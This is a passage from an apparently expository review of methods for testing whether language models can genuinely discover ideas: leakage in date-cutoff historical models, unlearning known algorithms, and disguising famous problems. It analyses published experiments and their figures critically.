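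Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's text with an anachronism classifier, a program that uses n-grams (short runs of consecutive words) to estimate whether a document contains material from after the cutoff. "United Nations Security Council", for example, would be strong evidence of a date after 1930. The program scores whole documents, so a five-page modern preface in a 400-page book may barely change the score. Scoring each page separately might work better, although a page contains less evidence, and stricter filtering would discard more genuine old text. Levine and colleagues are working on more advanced classifiers.

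### Measuring leakage by asking about later events

Testers can also question the finished model. Luo and colleagues built a test called HISTORY-EVENT, starting with 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They removed descriptions that contained a year, then kept only the events that one of Google's Gemini models could date and explain correctly, which left 1,744. They described each event to a historical model and asked whether it knew of the event, what the event was and when it happened.

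The Gemini model then judged the answers by two standards. The relaxed standard requires some correct information beyond what was in the question, and the strict standard also requires the correct year. A correct answer about an event before the cutoff counts as recall, and one about a later event counts as leakage. The table gives the percentages for talkie's base version, the conversational versions of three models, and TimeCapsuleLLM, the small model trained on London texts.

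| Model | Cutoff | Recall, strict | Recall, relaxed | Leakage, strict | Leakage, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Talkie, base | 1930 | 2.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Talkie, conversational | 1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The leakage figures represent very few events. Conversational talkie's 0.9% is nine events out of 1,025, and TypewriterLM's 0.1% under the strict standard is one out of 1,168. Some answers that pass the relaxed standard could be lucky guesses, because the question already describes the event. But talkie has some later knowledge despite scoring 0.0% under the strict standard, as Levine and colleagues found when they asked it about Roosevelt.

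TimeCapsuleLLM has the lowest leakage score, but it recalled almost nothing from its own period. Even if its training text had included modern history books, it might have answered every question about the twentieth century wrong. A low leakage score is good evidence that later knowledge was kept out only if the model can recall most of what it was supposed to learn.

Talkie's two versions show the same problem. Both were pretrained on the same text, with the same amount of leakage. Yet measured leakage rose from 0.3% to 0.9% after conversational training, while recall of earlier events rose from 8.8% to 53.3%. The Claude models used in that training could have introduced some of the extra leakage, but most of the change probably happened because the model got better at answering questions.

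Dividing leakage by recall gives a rough correction. Under the relaxed standard, the result is about 1.7% for conversational talkie, 3.0% for TypewriterLM and 1.5% for GPT-1900. GPT-1900 then looks only slightly cleaner than talkie, even though its raw leakage score is less than a quarter as high. The correction assumes that a model recalls leaked events as easily as events from its own period. It probably recalls them less easily, because a few stray documents would mention them less often, so the true proportion of later events in the training text is likely to be higher than these figures. The ranking is also very uncertain because GPT-1900 gave only two or three leaked answers.

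The surprise measure can miss small leaks of later knowledge. GPT-1900, talkie and TypewriterLM all assign higher surprise to later events on average, as expected. But an average over a thousand events would hardly change if the model knew nine of them well, and one leaked account of the target could be enough to spoil a discovery test.

Such tests are harder to use for discoveries. Nobody in 1913 could have worked out that Czechoslovakia would become a republic in 1918, so a correct answer is good evidence of leakage. But the model is supposed to be able to work out a scientific target, so a correct answer could mean either leakage or success. The tester therefore has to ask about related facts that the model couldn't work out by reasoning. For general relativity, these might include who led the 1919 eclipse expeditions or where the observers went. If a model with a 1911 cutoff knows these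 things, its derivation of the theory deserves little trust. Even if it doesn't, the training text could still contain an anonymous explanation of curved spacetime.

Testers should also search the training text itself, as Luo and colleagues did when they traced the Czechoslovak answer to its source. They have not yet found the source of another leak, in which TypewriterLM dated the founding of the International Labour Organization to 1919.

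### Models dated year by year

Finance researchers face much the same problem, which they call lookahead bias. To find out whether a language model could have predicted share prices from the news, they test it on past news and prices. If the model was trained on later text, that text may reveal which companies did well, making the model's predictions look better than they could have been at the time.

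Several groups have trained series of models with successive cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on old Polish texts, describes an early example, TiMaGPT, a set of twelve small models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. Its developers used Wikipedia pages as they stood before each cutoff, which keeps out later edits. He et al. trained two models for each year from 1999 to 2024. The larger models in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* were also post-trained on examples filtered to remove references to events after the cutoff.

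He and colleagues checked for leakage by having their models complete lists of American presidents. Models in one of their two series named 77 of 78 presidents correctly when the inauguration fell before the model's cutoff, and 4 of 78 when it came later. All four later successes were Donald Trump's return in 2025, given by models with cutoffs from 2017 to 2020. He and colleagues do not count these as leakage, because Trump was the last name in the list the models were given and these models tend to repeat the latest name. In a second test, which covered events such as the Brexit referendum and the release of ChatGPT, no model in either series identified an event from after its cutoff.

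They also found modest lookahead bias in predicting returns from news, where their models performed about as well as a much larger model trained on later text. That result doesn't carry over to discovery tests, where a single leaked explanation may be the whole answer.

A yearly series could, however, help tell recall from discovery. For a result first published in 2015, testers could put the same question to models with cutoffs from 2012 to 2018. If the recovery rate is near zero until the 2015 model and then jumps, the later models are probably recalling the published answer. If the 2013 and 2014 models already reach the result often, and searches of their training text find no trace of it, recall is a much less likely explanation.

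## Removing known algorithms from trained models

Unlearning is meant to remove a single result from a modern model without the loss of general ability that a date cutoff causes. Developers mostly use it to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous material, but *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposed using it to test whether a model can make discoveries.

### Yang's proposal

The tester first chooses a target and identifies what Yang calls its forget-closure, which includes every statement and paraphrase of the target, the intermediate results that lead to it, and any longer chain of reasoning from which the model could reconstruct it. The tester then unlearns the whole closure and checks whether the knowledge is gone by asking reworded questions, looking for traces in the model's internal activity, and seeing whether a little further training brings it back. Finally, the model receives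 axioms and tools and has to derive the target again. A proof checker such as Lean, or a hidden set of test cases, determines whether it has succeeded.

One of Yang's suggested targets is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt (KMP) algorithm, which finds a short pattern in a long text. Suppose the pattern is ABABC and a program has matched ABAB, but the next letter is not C. A simple program would go back and start again one letter after the point where the match began. KMP uses a table, prepared from the pattern alone, which shows that the second AB could be the start of a new match, so the program continues without rereading any of the text. Yang suggests that the model might derive the method by reasoning about prefix functions. But the prefix function is essentially that table, so a prompt that mentioned it would reveal the central idea.

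The boundary of the forget-closure is also hard to set. A model could reconstruct a theorem from its axioms, but the test has to leave those axioms in. The tester must decide how much of the knowledge between the axioms and the theorem to remove, and that decision largely determines how difficult the discovery will be.

Removing a wide range of related knowledge can also damage the model. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, studied this with facts about Harry Potter characters. A model that no longer states that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it knows that Arthur is the father of both. The researchers removed 100 such facts from Gemma-4-31B, first alone and then together with all the supporting facts they had found. With two of the five unlearning methods they tried, the wider removal lowered the model's score on a reasoning benchmark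 from 0.81 to zero. Removing only enough supporting facts to break each chain of inference kept the score at about 0.7 with those methods, but the forgetting was less thorough. Qwen3.5-27B, however, lost almost no reasoning ability even under the wider removal.

### How Zhao and colleagues removed an algorithm

Yang's paper reports no experiments. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a large experiment in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, which covered 10 algorithms when it was published in April and 20 when it was revised in October. They removed each algorithm separately from each of three open models, including Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Gemma-4-12B. The algorithms range from the Euclidean algorithm for greatest common divisors, which is over 2,000 years old, to Strassen's method for multiplying matrices. Each time, they removed only the target algorithm, not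 a full forget-closure.

Their training minimises

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss.

The forget loss falls as the model's answers to questions about the target earn more reward. The retain loss falls as its answers to about 20,000 unrelated prompts come closer to the original model's. The weight λ determines how much the training protects other abilities.

An answer earns a reward of 1 if it is readable and reveals nothing about the target, and 0 otherwise. An LLM judge checks both conditions. Without the readability condition, nonsense would also earn a reward of 1. In one example, a request for code for Dijkstra's algorithm produced an answer about acne medication and tsetse flies.

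For each question, the model writes several answers, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so training makes the first answer more likely. If all four score 0, none is above average, so the model learns nothing. This usually happens at the start of training, because a model that knows an algorithm normally explains it when asked.

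Zhao and colleagues therefore first trained the models to say they didn't know the target algorithm. They replaced the algorithm's name with a random string in questions about it and collected the original model's answers, which tended to say that it had never heard of such an algorithm. They then put the real name back and trained the model on about 3,000 of these question-answer pairs. In the main stage, they started each answer with "Okay, I remember it:" so that the model couldn't earn the reward just by learning to open with a refusal.

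The test for forgetting used about 50 questions per algorithm, and a judge marked each answer five times. On average, the three models appeared to have forgotten the target in 90 to 96% of cases. For Dijkstra's algorithm the figure was only 72 to 82%, so successes with that target need particular caution.

### The tasks and the hints

In each task, the model must invent a program that solves a problem within a stated limit on running time. The model can run Python code and has up to 20 rounds to submit a program and correct it. Zhao and colleagues wrote eight versions of each problem, some of them as stories, and ran 128 attempts per model and target at each of three hint levels.

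A program has to give correct output and run about as fast as a reference version of the target. The researchers also read every program that passed these tests, which proved necessary in one task. The task asks for the element that fills more than half of a list, using little memory, and the target algorithm keeps one candidate and a running count. Gemma-4-12B's program instead checked 64 positions chosen by a fixed formula. If the positions had been random, the chance of missing the majority element would have been below 1 in 2⁶⁴. But because the formula is fixed, someone could construct a list on which the program fails, so the researchers rejected it. The idea was still reasonable, but a count of recovered targets would not include it.

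The time limit can also reveal part of the answer. Multiplying two matrices by splitting each into four blocks usually takes eight smaller multiplications. Volker Strassen found in 1969 that seven are enough. Doubling the size of the matrices then multiplies the work by about seven, so the running time grows as n^(log₂ 7), or roughly n^2.81. The task states this limit exactly, so a model that knows how such methods scale can work out that it needs seven multiplications. Strassen didn't know that seven were enough until he found them. The model still has to find the right seven products, which is most of the difficulty.

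Level 1 hints give a general idea and level 2 hints give detailed steps, but how much each level reveals varies by algorithm. For Strassen's method, the level 1 hint is to use fewer than eight multiplications, with no explanation of how, while the level 2 hint lists all seven products and explains how to combine them. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the level 1 hint already gives the whole idea, which is to keep choosing the unvisited node that seems closest to the start and use it to update its neighbours.

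### What the models recovered

For 9 of the 20 algorithms, no model succeeded without a hint. If 128 independent attempts all fail, the true recovery rate is probably below about 2.3%, so these failures are unlikely to be bad luck. The three models' recovery rates, averaged over all the targets, were 30.1%, 6.6% and 35.2%. With the step-by-step hints, the rates rose to 72.5%, 46.6% and 73.2%.

The models tended to recover algorithms with a simple structure or central idea. In the April experiments, when given no hints, all three failed to recover KMP, Strassen's method and Manacher's algorithm, which finds the longest stretch of text that reads the same in both directions. They often recovered the Euclidean algorithm and Gray codes, which are lists of binary numbers in which neighbours differ by one digit. Zhao and colleagues noted that the problem statements for those two leave few possible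 solutions. The pattern therefore reflects how much the problem statement reveals as well as how hard the idea is.

### Two attempts at Dijkstra's algorithm

Edsger Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route from one node of a network to every other node. The example in the task has five nodes and six one-way edges: 1 to 2 (length 10), 1 to 3 (5), 3 to 2 (2), 2 to 4 (1), 3 to 5 (9) and 5 to 4 (4). The algorithm starts at node 1 and finalizes the shortest distance to each node, nearest first.

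| Node settled | Its distance | Distances updated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | node 2 to 10, node 3 to 5 |
| 3 | 5 | node 2 to 7, node 5 to 14 |
| 2 | 7 | node 4 to 8 |
| 4 | 8 | none |
| 5 | 14 | none |

The program can settle node 3 at 5 because any other route to it would first pass through a node at least as far away, and no edge has a negative length. With N nodes, the program scans the list of unsettled nodes N times, so it takes about N² steps plus one for each edge. The slower Bellman–Ford algorithm goes through all the edges up to N − 1 times. In a network of 1,000 nodes where almost every pair is connected, Bellman–Ford could take a billion steps instead of a few million.

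In one successful attempt, Qwen3-4B-Thinking first considered Bellman–Ford and another standard method, found both too slow, and gave up for that round. It then submitted a program that treated every edge as length 1 and gave wrong answers. Its next submission used Bellman–Ford and ran out of time. In the fourth round, the model wrote that it could meet the time limit without a heap by scanning all unprocessed nodes for the one with the smallest distance. This program passed, taking 0.85 seconds on the slower test.

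The remark about a heap, a data structure that gives quick access to the smallest item, suggests that the model retained some knowledge of Dijkstra's algorithm. Textbooks usually describe two versions, one that uses a heap and one that scans the list. The model may have partly retained both and been choosing between them.

In a failed attempt, the same model worked on a version of the problem about altars connected by leylines. It again began with Bellman–Ford. In round 10, it considered processing nodes in order of their current distance, which is the central idea of Dijkstra's algorithm. But it dismissed this as belonging to Prim's algorithm and submitted Bellman–Ford again. By round 20, it was still submitting Bellman–Ford and suggesting that the problem's time limit might be a mistake.

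Prim's algorithm finds the cheapest set of edges that connects a whole network. It works almost exactly like Dijkstra's, except that it ranks each new node by the length of a single edge:

Prim: rank of v = length of edge (u, v)

Dijkstra: rank of v = distance to u + length of edge (u, v).

A model that still knows Prim's algorithm is therefore one addition away from the target. By Yang's standard, Prim's algorithm probably belongs in the forget-closure. But Dijkstra published both methods in the same short 1959 paper, so a model that keeps Prim's algorithm may not have much more help than he had.

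### Feedback after a failed attempt

When a program fails, a verifier writes a diagnosis. The verifier is a language model instructed to explain the failure without revealing the solution. By default, it is the same unlearned model. In the April experiments, Zhao and colleagues compared three arrangements for Qwen3-4B-Thinking without hints.

| Target | No verifier | The model itself | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
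|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | 11.7% | 22.7% | 49.2% |
| Bellman–Ford | 2.3% | 15.6% | 72.7% |
| Euclidean | 36.7% | 64.8% | 71.9% |
| Average of ten targets | 9.5% | 21.8% | 34.8% |

Without a verifier, the model's answers became shorter and less varied from round to round, which the researchers call thought collapse. In one such run, the model concluded by round 10 that the stated time limit must be wrong, and it later resubmitted the same failed program with hardly any reasoning. Having the model diagnose its own failures more than doubled its average recovery rate, even though the verifier had no information that the model lacked.

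The results with DeepSeek-V3.2 are harder to interpret because that model still knows all the targets. Its diagnoses could help by explaining errors clearly, but its choice of which error to mention could also steer the unlearned model towards the solution. A modern judge grading GPT-1900's physics can cause the same kind of leakage. The jump for Bellman–Ford, from 15.6% to 72.7%, looks especially suspicious. Testers could check for leakage by giving the diagnoses alone to a separate unlearned model and asking it to identify the method.

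### Blocking only the name

Zhao and colleagues also tried a much weaker barrier, in which they left the original models' parameters unchanged and only prevented the models from writing the target's name. Recovery rates still fell by 19 to 39%. The researchers think this shows that the models rely too much on memorised knowledge. Blocking the name removes no knowledge of how the algorithm works, so a model that could derive the method from the problem shouldn't need the name.

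The block may also just disrupt the model's reasoning. If a model has written "the standard method here is called" and can't write the right name, it may write a wrong one and then follow that algorithm instead. Blocking the name of an unrelated but equally familiar algorithm would show how much of the drop comes from such disruption. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about tests that hide familiar names in the question, since a model may do worse without a name while still knowing everything else about the answer.

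### Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

In most recent experiments, the knowledge remains in the model after attempts to remove it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used several common methods to make a model forget a set of research abstracts and computer code. One method reduced the model's accuracy on this material from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%. A single pass of further training on the same material restored its accuracy to about 77%.

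By itself, this might only show that the model learned the material again. But *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes forgotten content returning after training on harmless data that didn't contain it. This may happen because, as *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes, some neurons learn to suppress the display of knowledge that remains in the model.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports a better-controlled experiment. The researchers trained one model on all four arithmetic operations and another on only addition and subtraction. They then trained the first model to copy the second's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When both were then trained on multiplication and division, the first learned much faster, so it had kept something that its behaviour no longer showed. A fresh model trained to copy the same outputs learned about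 as slowly as the second model.

Researchers can also look for the knowledge inside the model. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained small decoders to read answers from a model's intermediate layers. After unlearning by one common method, a model gave 2004 as the year of a party described in the news, while the decoder recovered the correct year, 2005. They also proved that a model's output can hide information completely. A model's last layer gives every possible next token a score V, and the probability of token i is

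exp(V_i) / Σ_j exp(V_j).

If a change inside the model adds the same amount to every score, that amount cancels out and the probabilities stay the same. The model could therefore encode a forgotten answer in such a change without affecting what it writes. Knowledge that affects no later calculation would do no harm in a discovery test, but knowledge in the middle layers could still guide the model's reasoning over 20 rounds of attempts.

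Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not remove everything. None of these experiments used exactly that method, but its first stage trains the model to say that it doesn't know, and *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models trained to answer this way quickly regain the knowledge when retrained on it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also concludes that most methods of this general type only suppress behaviour. Much of the knowledge that Zhao and colleagues tried to remove was therefore probably still present in the models they tested.

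Lee and colleagues also offer a way to make forgotten knowledge harder to recover. They add random noise to a copy of an unlearned model's parameters, then train the copy to imitate the unlearned model, which restores its permitted abilities but few of the forgotten ones. Their strongest version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered text, while using 60 to 80% as much computation. Zhao and colleagues tried a mild form of this in April, and the same set of algorithms remained recoverable. However, they kept 90% of the value of every parameter, which corresponds to the least noise in the range Lee and colleagues explored, so a lot of hidden knowledge could have survived.

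### Is the recovery rate an upper bound?

Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on a model's ability to invent. They reason that leftover knowledge can only help the model, so its true inventive ability must be lower than its score. They conclude that current language models have a limited ability to invent foundational algorithms. In their April version, they were more optimistic and took the successes as a sign of a genuine capacity for invention.

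The upper bound holds only if unlearning leaves the model's other abilities intact, but it sometimes damages them. After Gemma-4-12B unlearned one of the algorithms, its score on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, fell from 82.2 to 45.6. A model that has lost so much mathematical ability may fail to invent something the original model could have invented. The damage was usually smaller in the April experiments, where Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average AIME score fell from 81.3 to 77.0.

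The unlearning may also have trained the models not to make the discovery being tested. The judge is instructed to withhold the reward from any answer that correctly states the target's central mechanism, even if it is "presented as a fresh derivation". One training question, on finding the shortest path when no edge has a negative length, is almost the same as the later task. A model that derived Dijkstra's algorithm during unlearning would therefore become less likely to reason that way again. The judge is also told to penalise any suggestion that a priority queue, which returns items in order of size, could solve the shortest-path problem. In the failed attempt, the model considered using a priority queue and rejected it. It may have confused the approach with Prim's algorithm, but the training could also have caused the rejection.

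Comparing the models before and after unlearning raises further doubts. Qwen3-4B-Thinking had a recovery rate of zero for Strassen's method even before unlearning, so its later failure isn't evidence about the effect of removing the knowledge. Gemma-4-12B's rate for Dijkstra's algorithm rose from 52.3% before unlearning to 88.3% afterwards. This may be because the model was prompted for a brand-new approach instead of an adaptation of existing algorithms, so it might avoid Dijkstra's algorithm if it recognises it. The rise could also be due to chance variation in training, since the researchers ran the unlearning only once for each pair of model and algorithm. Repeating the 128 attempts can't show how much the results vary between unlearning runs.

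The results with hints partly support the researchers' conclusion. The same altered models did far better when given step-by-step instructions, so they could still write and correct many of the programs once they had the idea. For those algorithms, general damage is a less convincing explanation of the failures without hints. But following instructions takes less ability than searching for a method, and a hint may overcome a trained reluctance to mention the idea. Even with the full instructions, between 27% and 53% of attempts failed. If a model can't write a program after being told how it works, its failure to invent the algorithm is weak evidence about its inventiveness.

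The recovery rate also depends on how much help the test provides, as the verifier results show. In another April experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking further training on the test problem itself, with faster correct programs earning more reward. With the full instructions for Strassen's method, the model went from solving none of the eight versions to solving five. Any upper bound therefore applies only to a particular model with a particular amount of feedback and training. It is even weaker evidence about the leading models, which are far larger than Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Gemma-4-12B.

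Testers could measure how much unlearning damages general ability by removing one algorithm and asking for another. If Gemma-4-12B has unlearned only Huffman coding, a data compression method, it should still produce Dijkstra's algorithm as often as the original model does. Any fall in that rate would indicate the extent of the damage. Testers could also reward the model during unlearning for deriving the target from the problem, and penalise it only for recalling the target by name or reciting a textbook account. The judge would then have to tell derivation from recall, and researchers began withholding the answer because that is difficult.

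## Famous ideas posed as puzzles without their names

The easiest barrier to set up is to remove every word from the question that would identify the answer. This limits what the model reads, whereas Zhao and colleagues limited what a model could write by blocking an algorithm's name. The method doesn't change the model, so it works with any model, including leading ones that outsiders can't retrain.

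The drawback is that the model may still know the answer. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a set of discovery tasks built on published data, uses the term "protocol-level blindness" for cases where testers can prove that the answer never entered the task, but not that the model never trained on the original paper.

### How AInstein turns papers into puzzles

Mishra and colleagues first presented AInstein as a way to recast landmark discoveries as puzzles, but their published results come from 1,214 recent and mostly less famous machine learning papers accepted at ICLR 2025, a leading conference. Using recent papers also makes the models less likely to have seen the ideas in training, because their knowledge cutoffs fall before the conference's submission deadline in autumn 2024. GPT-OSS-120B, which has a cutoff of June 2024, could still have seen some of the ideas, since researchers often post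 a paper online months before submitting it to a conference.

A language model reads a paper's abstract and writes the research question in two or three sentences. It is instructed to keep the scientific problem and its constraints without hinting at the solution. A critic model rates the draft on four scales, including how much of the solution it gives away, and sends back drafts that fail. A separate model then reviews the result. Another copy of a language model, the solver, receives only the question and proposes a method in three to five sentences. The proposal goes through the same two rounds of review.

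The questions scored about 2 out of 10 for giving away the solution, but language models assigned those scores. One question was how to build an associative memory, a network that retrieves stored items from partial cues, for hierarchical data, "given that Euclidean representations distort deep tree-like structures". The published answer was to move the memory into hyperbolic space, a kind of curved space. GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral-24B both proposed this, and Mishra and colleagues call it a clean rediscovery.

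But the question almost reveals the answer. A tree that splits in two at each step has 2^d branches at depth d, or over a million at depth 20. In flat space, a circle of radius d has circumference 2πd, so the room for branches grows only 20-fold between depth 1 and depth 20. In the hyperbolic plane, the circumference is 2π sinh(d), which grows exponentially, as the tree does. Machine learning researchers have used hyperbolic space for hierarchies since at least 2017. A model told that flat space distorts trees can retrieve this standard remedy and apply it to associative memories. That is reasonable research, but a much smaller step than "rediscovery" suggests.

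### Rediscovery or a different solution

An LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scores each proposal from 0 to 5 on how well it solves the problem and, separately, on how closely it matches the original abstract. A match score of 5 means the proposal states the paper's core idea, and a 4 means it captures the main thrust with minor variations. The table gives results for puzzles that GPT-OSS-120B wrote, with the same model also acting as the outside reviewer.

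| Solver | Solves the problem (5) | Matches the paper (5) | Matches the paper (4 or 5) | "Novel and valid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74.1% | 19.1% | 83.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen-235B | 43.8% | 7.7% | 69.0% | 40.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 34.6% | 6.4% | 65.7% | 31.8% |

Mishra and colleagues conclude that models are better at finding valid alternatives than at reproducing the human solution, but the table doesn't support this well. Only 16.2% of GPT-OSS-120B's proposals scored 3 or lower for matching the paper, yet 59.4% counted as novel and valid. At least 43% therefore counted as novel even though the judge had found that they captured the main thrust of the published idea. At most 16% could be both a full solution and a clearly different idea.

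The novelty figure is even harder to interpret when the judge changes. With Qwen-235B as judge, 84.1% of GPT-OSS-120B's proposals solved the problem and 17.9% matched the paper exactly, but only 14.8% were reported as novel and valid. If the first two figures are right, at least 66% of the proposals solved the problem without matching exactly, so the 14.8% must use another definition or be a mistake. The exact-match rate is more dependable because it hardly changed between judges.

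The success rates have a different weakness because nobody built the proposed systems, and the judge decided from a few sentences whether a method would work. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 69.0% of the papers the conference had chosen for talks and 72.5% of those it had accepted only as posters. Perhaps the best papers don't pose harder problems, but the judge may also have rewarded proposals that merely sounded competent.

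Human experts saw much less difference between the models than the judge did. Twenty AI researchers made 480 comparisons on 96 problems drawn from the following year's conference. Their preferences put GPT-OSS-120B 26 Elo points ahead of Mistral-24B, which corresponds to winning about 54% of the time. The judge had passed GPT-OSS-120B more than twice as often as Mistral-24B. In a smaller tournament judged by the AInstein researchers, the published abstracts won 17 of 18 comparisons.

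A failure to match the paper can also be hard to interpret, because many of the questions have several good answers. One is how to make AI agents faster without changing their behaviour when each action has to wait for a reply from a remote server. The published method has a small, fast model guess the next actions and start them early, then discards any wrong guesses. Computer processors have long used the same technique. GPT-OSS-120B suggested storing and batching results, while Mistral-24B suggested running the agent locally. Mishra and colleagues see this as a typical failure to carry an idea from one field to another. They may be right, but the question doesn't rule out the models' answers, whereas the time limits in Zhao and colleagues' tasks ruled out slower algorithms.

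All three models date from 2025 and are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so the rates are weak evidence of how the best current systems would do on the same puzzles.

### Choosing between two theories with the names removed

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* avoids the problem of open-ended answers by offering a choice of two. Tianyu Wu gave a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2025 two rival accounts of some observations. The model had to pick the reinterpretation, which Wu uses to mean an account that makes the same predictions with less structure.

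Three of the five episodes were historical. One set Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's ether theory. Another concerned quasicrystals, materials whose atoms form an orderly pattern that never repeats, which Linus Pauling tried to explain as ordinary crystals grown together. The third concerned distant supernovae that looked fainter than expected, either because dark energy is speeding up the universe's expansion or because grey dust dims their light. Wu constructed the other two as controls.

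In the named condition, the model saw the real terms. In the blind condition, Wu replaced every identifier but kept the statistics on how well each account fitted the data. The bare condition also removed those statistics. The model answered each episode 12 times per condition, with the two accounts in random order.

| Episode | Trials per condition | Named | Blind | Bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 12 | 67% | 42% | 50% |
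| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 12 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals | 12 | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed episodes | 24 | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All | 60 | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Guessing would give 50%. Wu concludes that on these episodes the model behaved as though it was recalling the answer rather than judging the theories, but doesn't claim that this holds more widely. The sample is small, since the sixty trials are repeats of five questions, and a model that misjudges a question once will probably misjudge it again.

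### Disguises that fail silently

Relativity stayed at 100% because its algebra made it easy to identify. The factor 1/√(1 − v²), where v is speed as a fraction of the speed of light, appears throughout the theory. Renaming v as q gives 1/√(1 − q²), which anyone who has studied relativity would recognise. Benchmarks that rename the variables in known equations have the same problem.

If Wu had tested only the relativity episode, the perfect blind score would have looked like excellent evidence that the model could judge theories on their merits, even though the disguise had failed and the model had apparently recognised the episode. The overall blind score of 48% also hides how much worse the model did on the other four episodes, where it was right in only 17 of 48 trials (35%).

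Changing the numbers as well as the names is a stronger disguise, but it doesn't always work either. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) tested it on nine models, using boiling points and atomic weights that the models could often recite. To detect recall, the experimenters took the answers with the correct first digit and checked how often the second digit was also correct. It should be correct about 10% of the time by coincidence, and nearly always if the model remembers the value. For boiling points, it was correct 87% of the time without a disguise, 52% when the experimenters rescaled the values, and 27% when they also used generic names.

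Five of the nine models did no better than chance under the full disguise, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still scored 56%. The prompts included about 30 worked examples, and the stronger models could use these to work out the rescaling and apply it to values they remembered. A disguise that works on today's models may therefore fail on later ones. The disguise on the Kepler data discussed earlier would be easy to undo, since a model needs to recognise only one planet to find the multiplier.

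A description can identify a subject even when its name is withheld. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026), an audit of biology benchmarks, warns that describing a gene by its function can reveal which gene it is.

Testers can ask the model afterwards to identify the disguised problem. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) did this with well-known psychology experiments in which language models played the participants. On one experiment, a model identified the source every time and another did so in only 5% of runs, yet both reproduced the human result almost perfectly. On a different experiment, both usually recognised the source but failed to reproduce the result. So recognition is a reason to distrust a success, but it doesn't prove that the model used what it remembered. A model could also recognise a problem without saying so.

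### Lost recall or a harder question

A lower score after renaming may mean that the model had been relying on memory, but renaming can also make the question harder. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which replacing "Europe" with a code made it impossible to answer which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. In another case, the replacement left a medical question with only one answer option, and the model's answer changed from wrong to right.

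Ordinary words carry useful meaning too. *CTE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models predict software behavior, found that renaming lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. The renaming removed the names of software libraries, but also words like "withdraw", from which any reader can infer the code's purpose.

Something similar may have happened in Wu's experiment. No history book covers the two constructed episodes, so the model couldn't have remembered which account won. Yet its score on them fell from 20 to 6 out of 24, a bigger drop than on the historical episodes, where it fell from 32 to 23 out of 36. Guessing would usually score higher than 6 out of 24, so the renamed text may have made the wrong account look better.

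This suggests a control. The tester gives the model some problems whose answers it could know and some it could not, such as invented ones or results from after its cutoff. Both sets need to be similar in form and difficulty. The tester then renames both and compares the drops:

recall effect = (drop on known problems) − (drop on unknown problems).

For Wu's figures, this difference is 25 − 58 = −33 percentage points. Without relativity, where the disguise failed, it is 37.5 − 58.3, or about −21. If recall had caused the fall, the difference should be positive. Two constructed episodes are far too few to rule out recall, but the experiment doesn't establish that recall played a part.

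*ALIAS* (2026) applies this control more thoroughly, to about 110 tasks in which a model writes a specification in TLA+, a formal language for describing how a computer system should behave. It compares Qwen models that had trained on a task with ones that had not. Renaming lowered correctness by 4.9 points even on unseen tasks. Training on a task raised correctness by 7.6 points with the original names and by 4.2 with the new ones.

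Together these figures imply that scores on the familiar tasks dropped by about 8.3 points, of which only 3.4 came from lost recall, and that more than half of the benefit of having seen the answer remained after the renaming. The margins of error are wide, but it would probably be wrong to attribute the whole drop to memory or to assume that memory contributed nothing to the remaining score. The same renaming lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score from 28.3% to 18.2%, but separating lost recall from other causes of that drop would require a version of Opus 4.8 known not to have seen the tasks.

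Testers could also swap the names instead of removing them, for instance by describing the ether theory's equations in the language of relativity. A model that relies on the wording rather than the argument would then choose the wrong account. The question stays readable, but the contradictory wording could confuse a model that was reasoning properly.

Newer models do much better on disguised problems, at least in planning, where a model must find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with ordinary names and none with obscured names, while GPT-5 solved 205 and 152 respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the disguised types of problem, which could have helped it. But on four types it did not identify, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total when the names were obscured,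 so recognition probably doesn't explain most of its success on those four. The near-chance score of Wu's small 2025 model is therefore a poor guide to how a leading model would do on the same five episodes.

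## Recovering known physical laws from data

Researchers were testing discovery programs on tables of measurements by the late 1970s, long before language models. These programs were not trained on physics texts, so the main worry is not that they recalled a law but that researchers who already knew it set up the task in a way that made it easier to find.

### How symbolic regression searches

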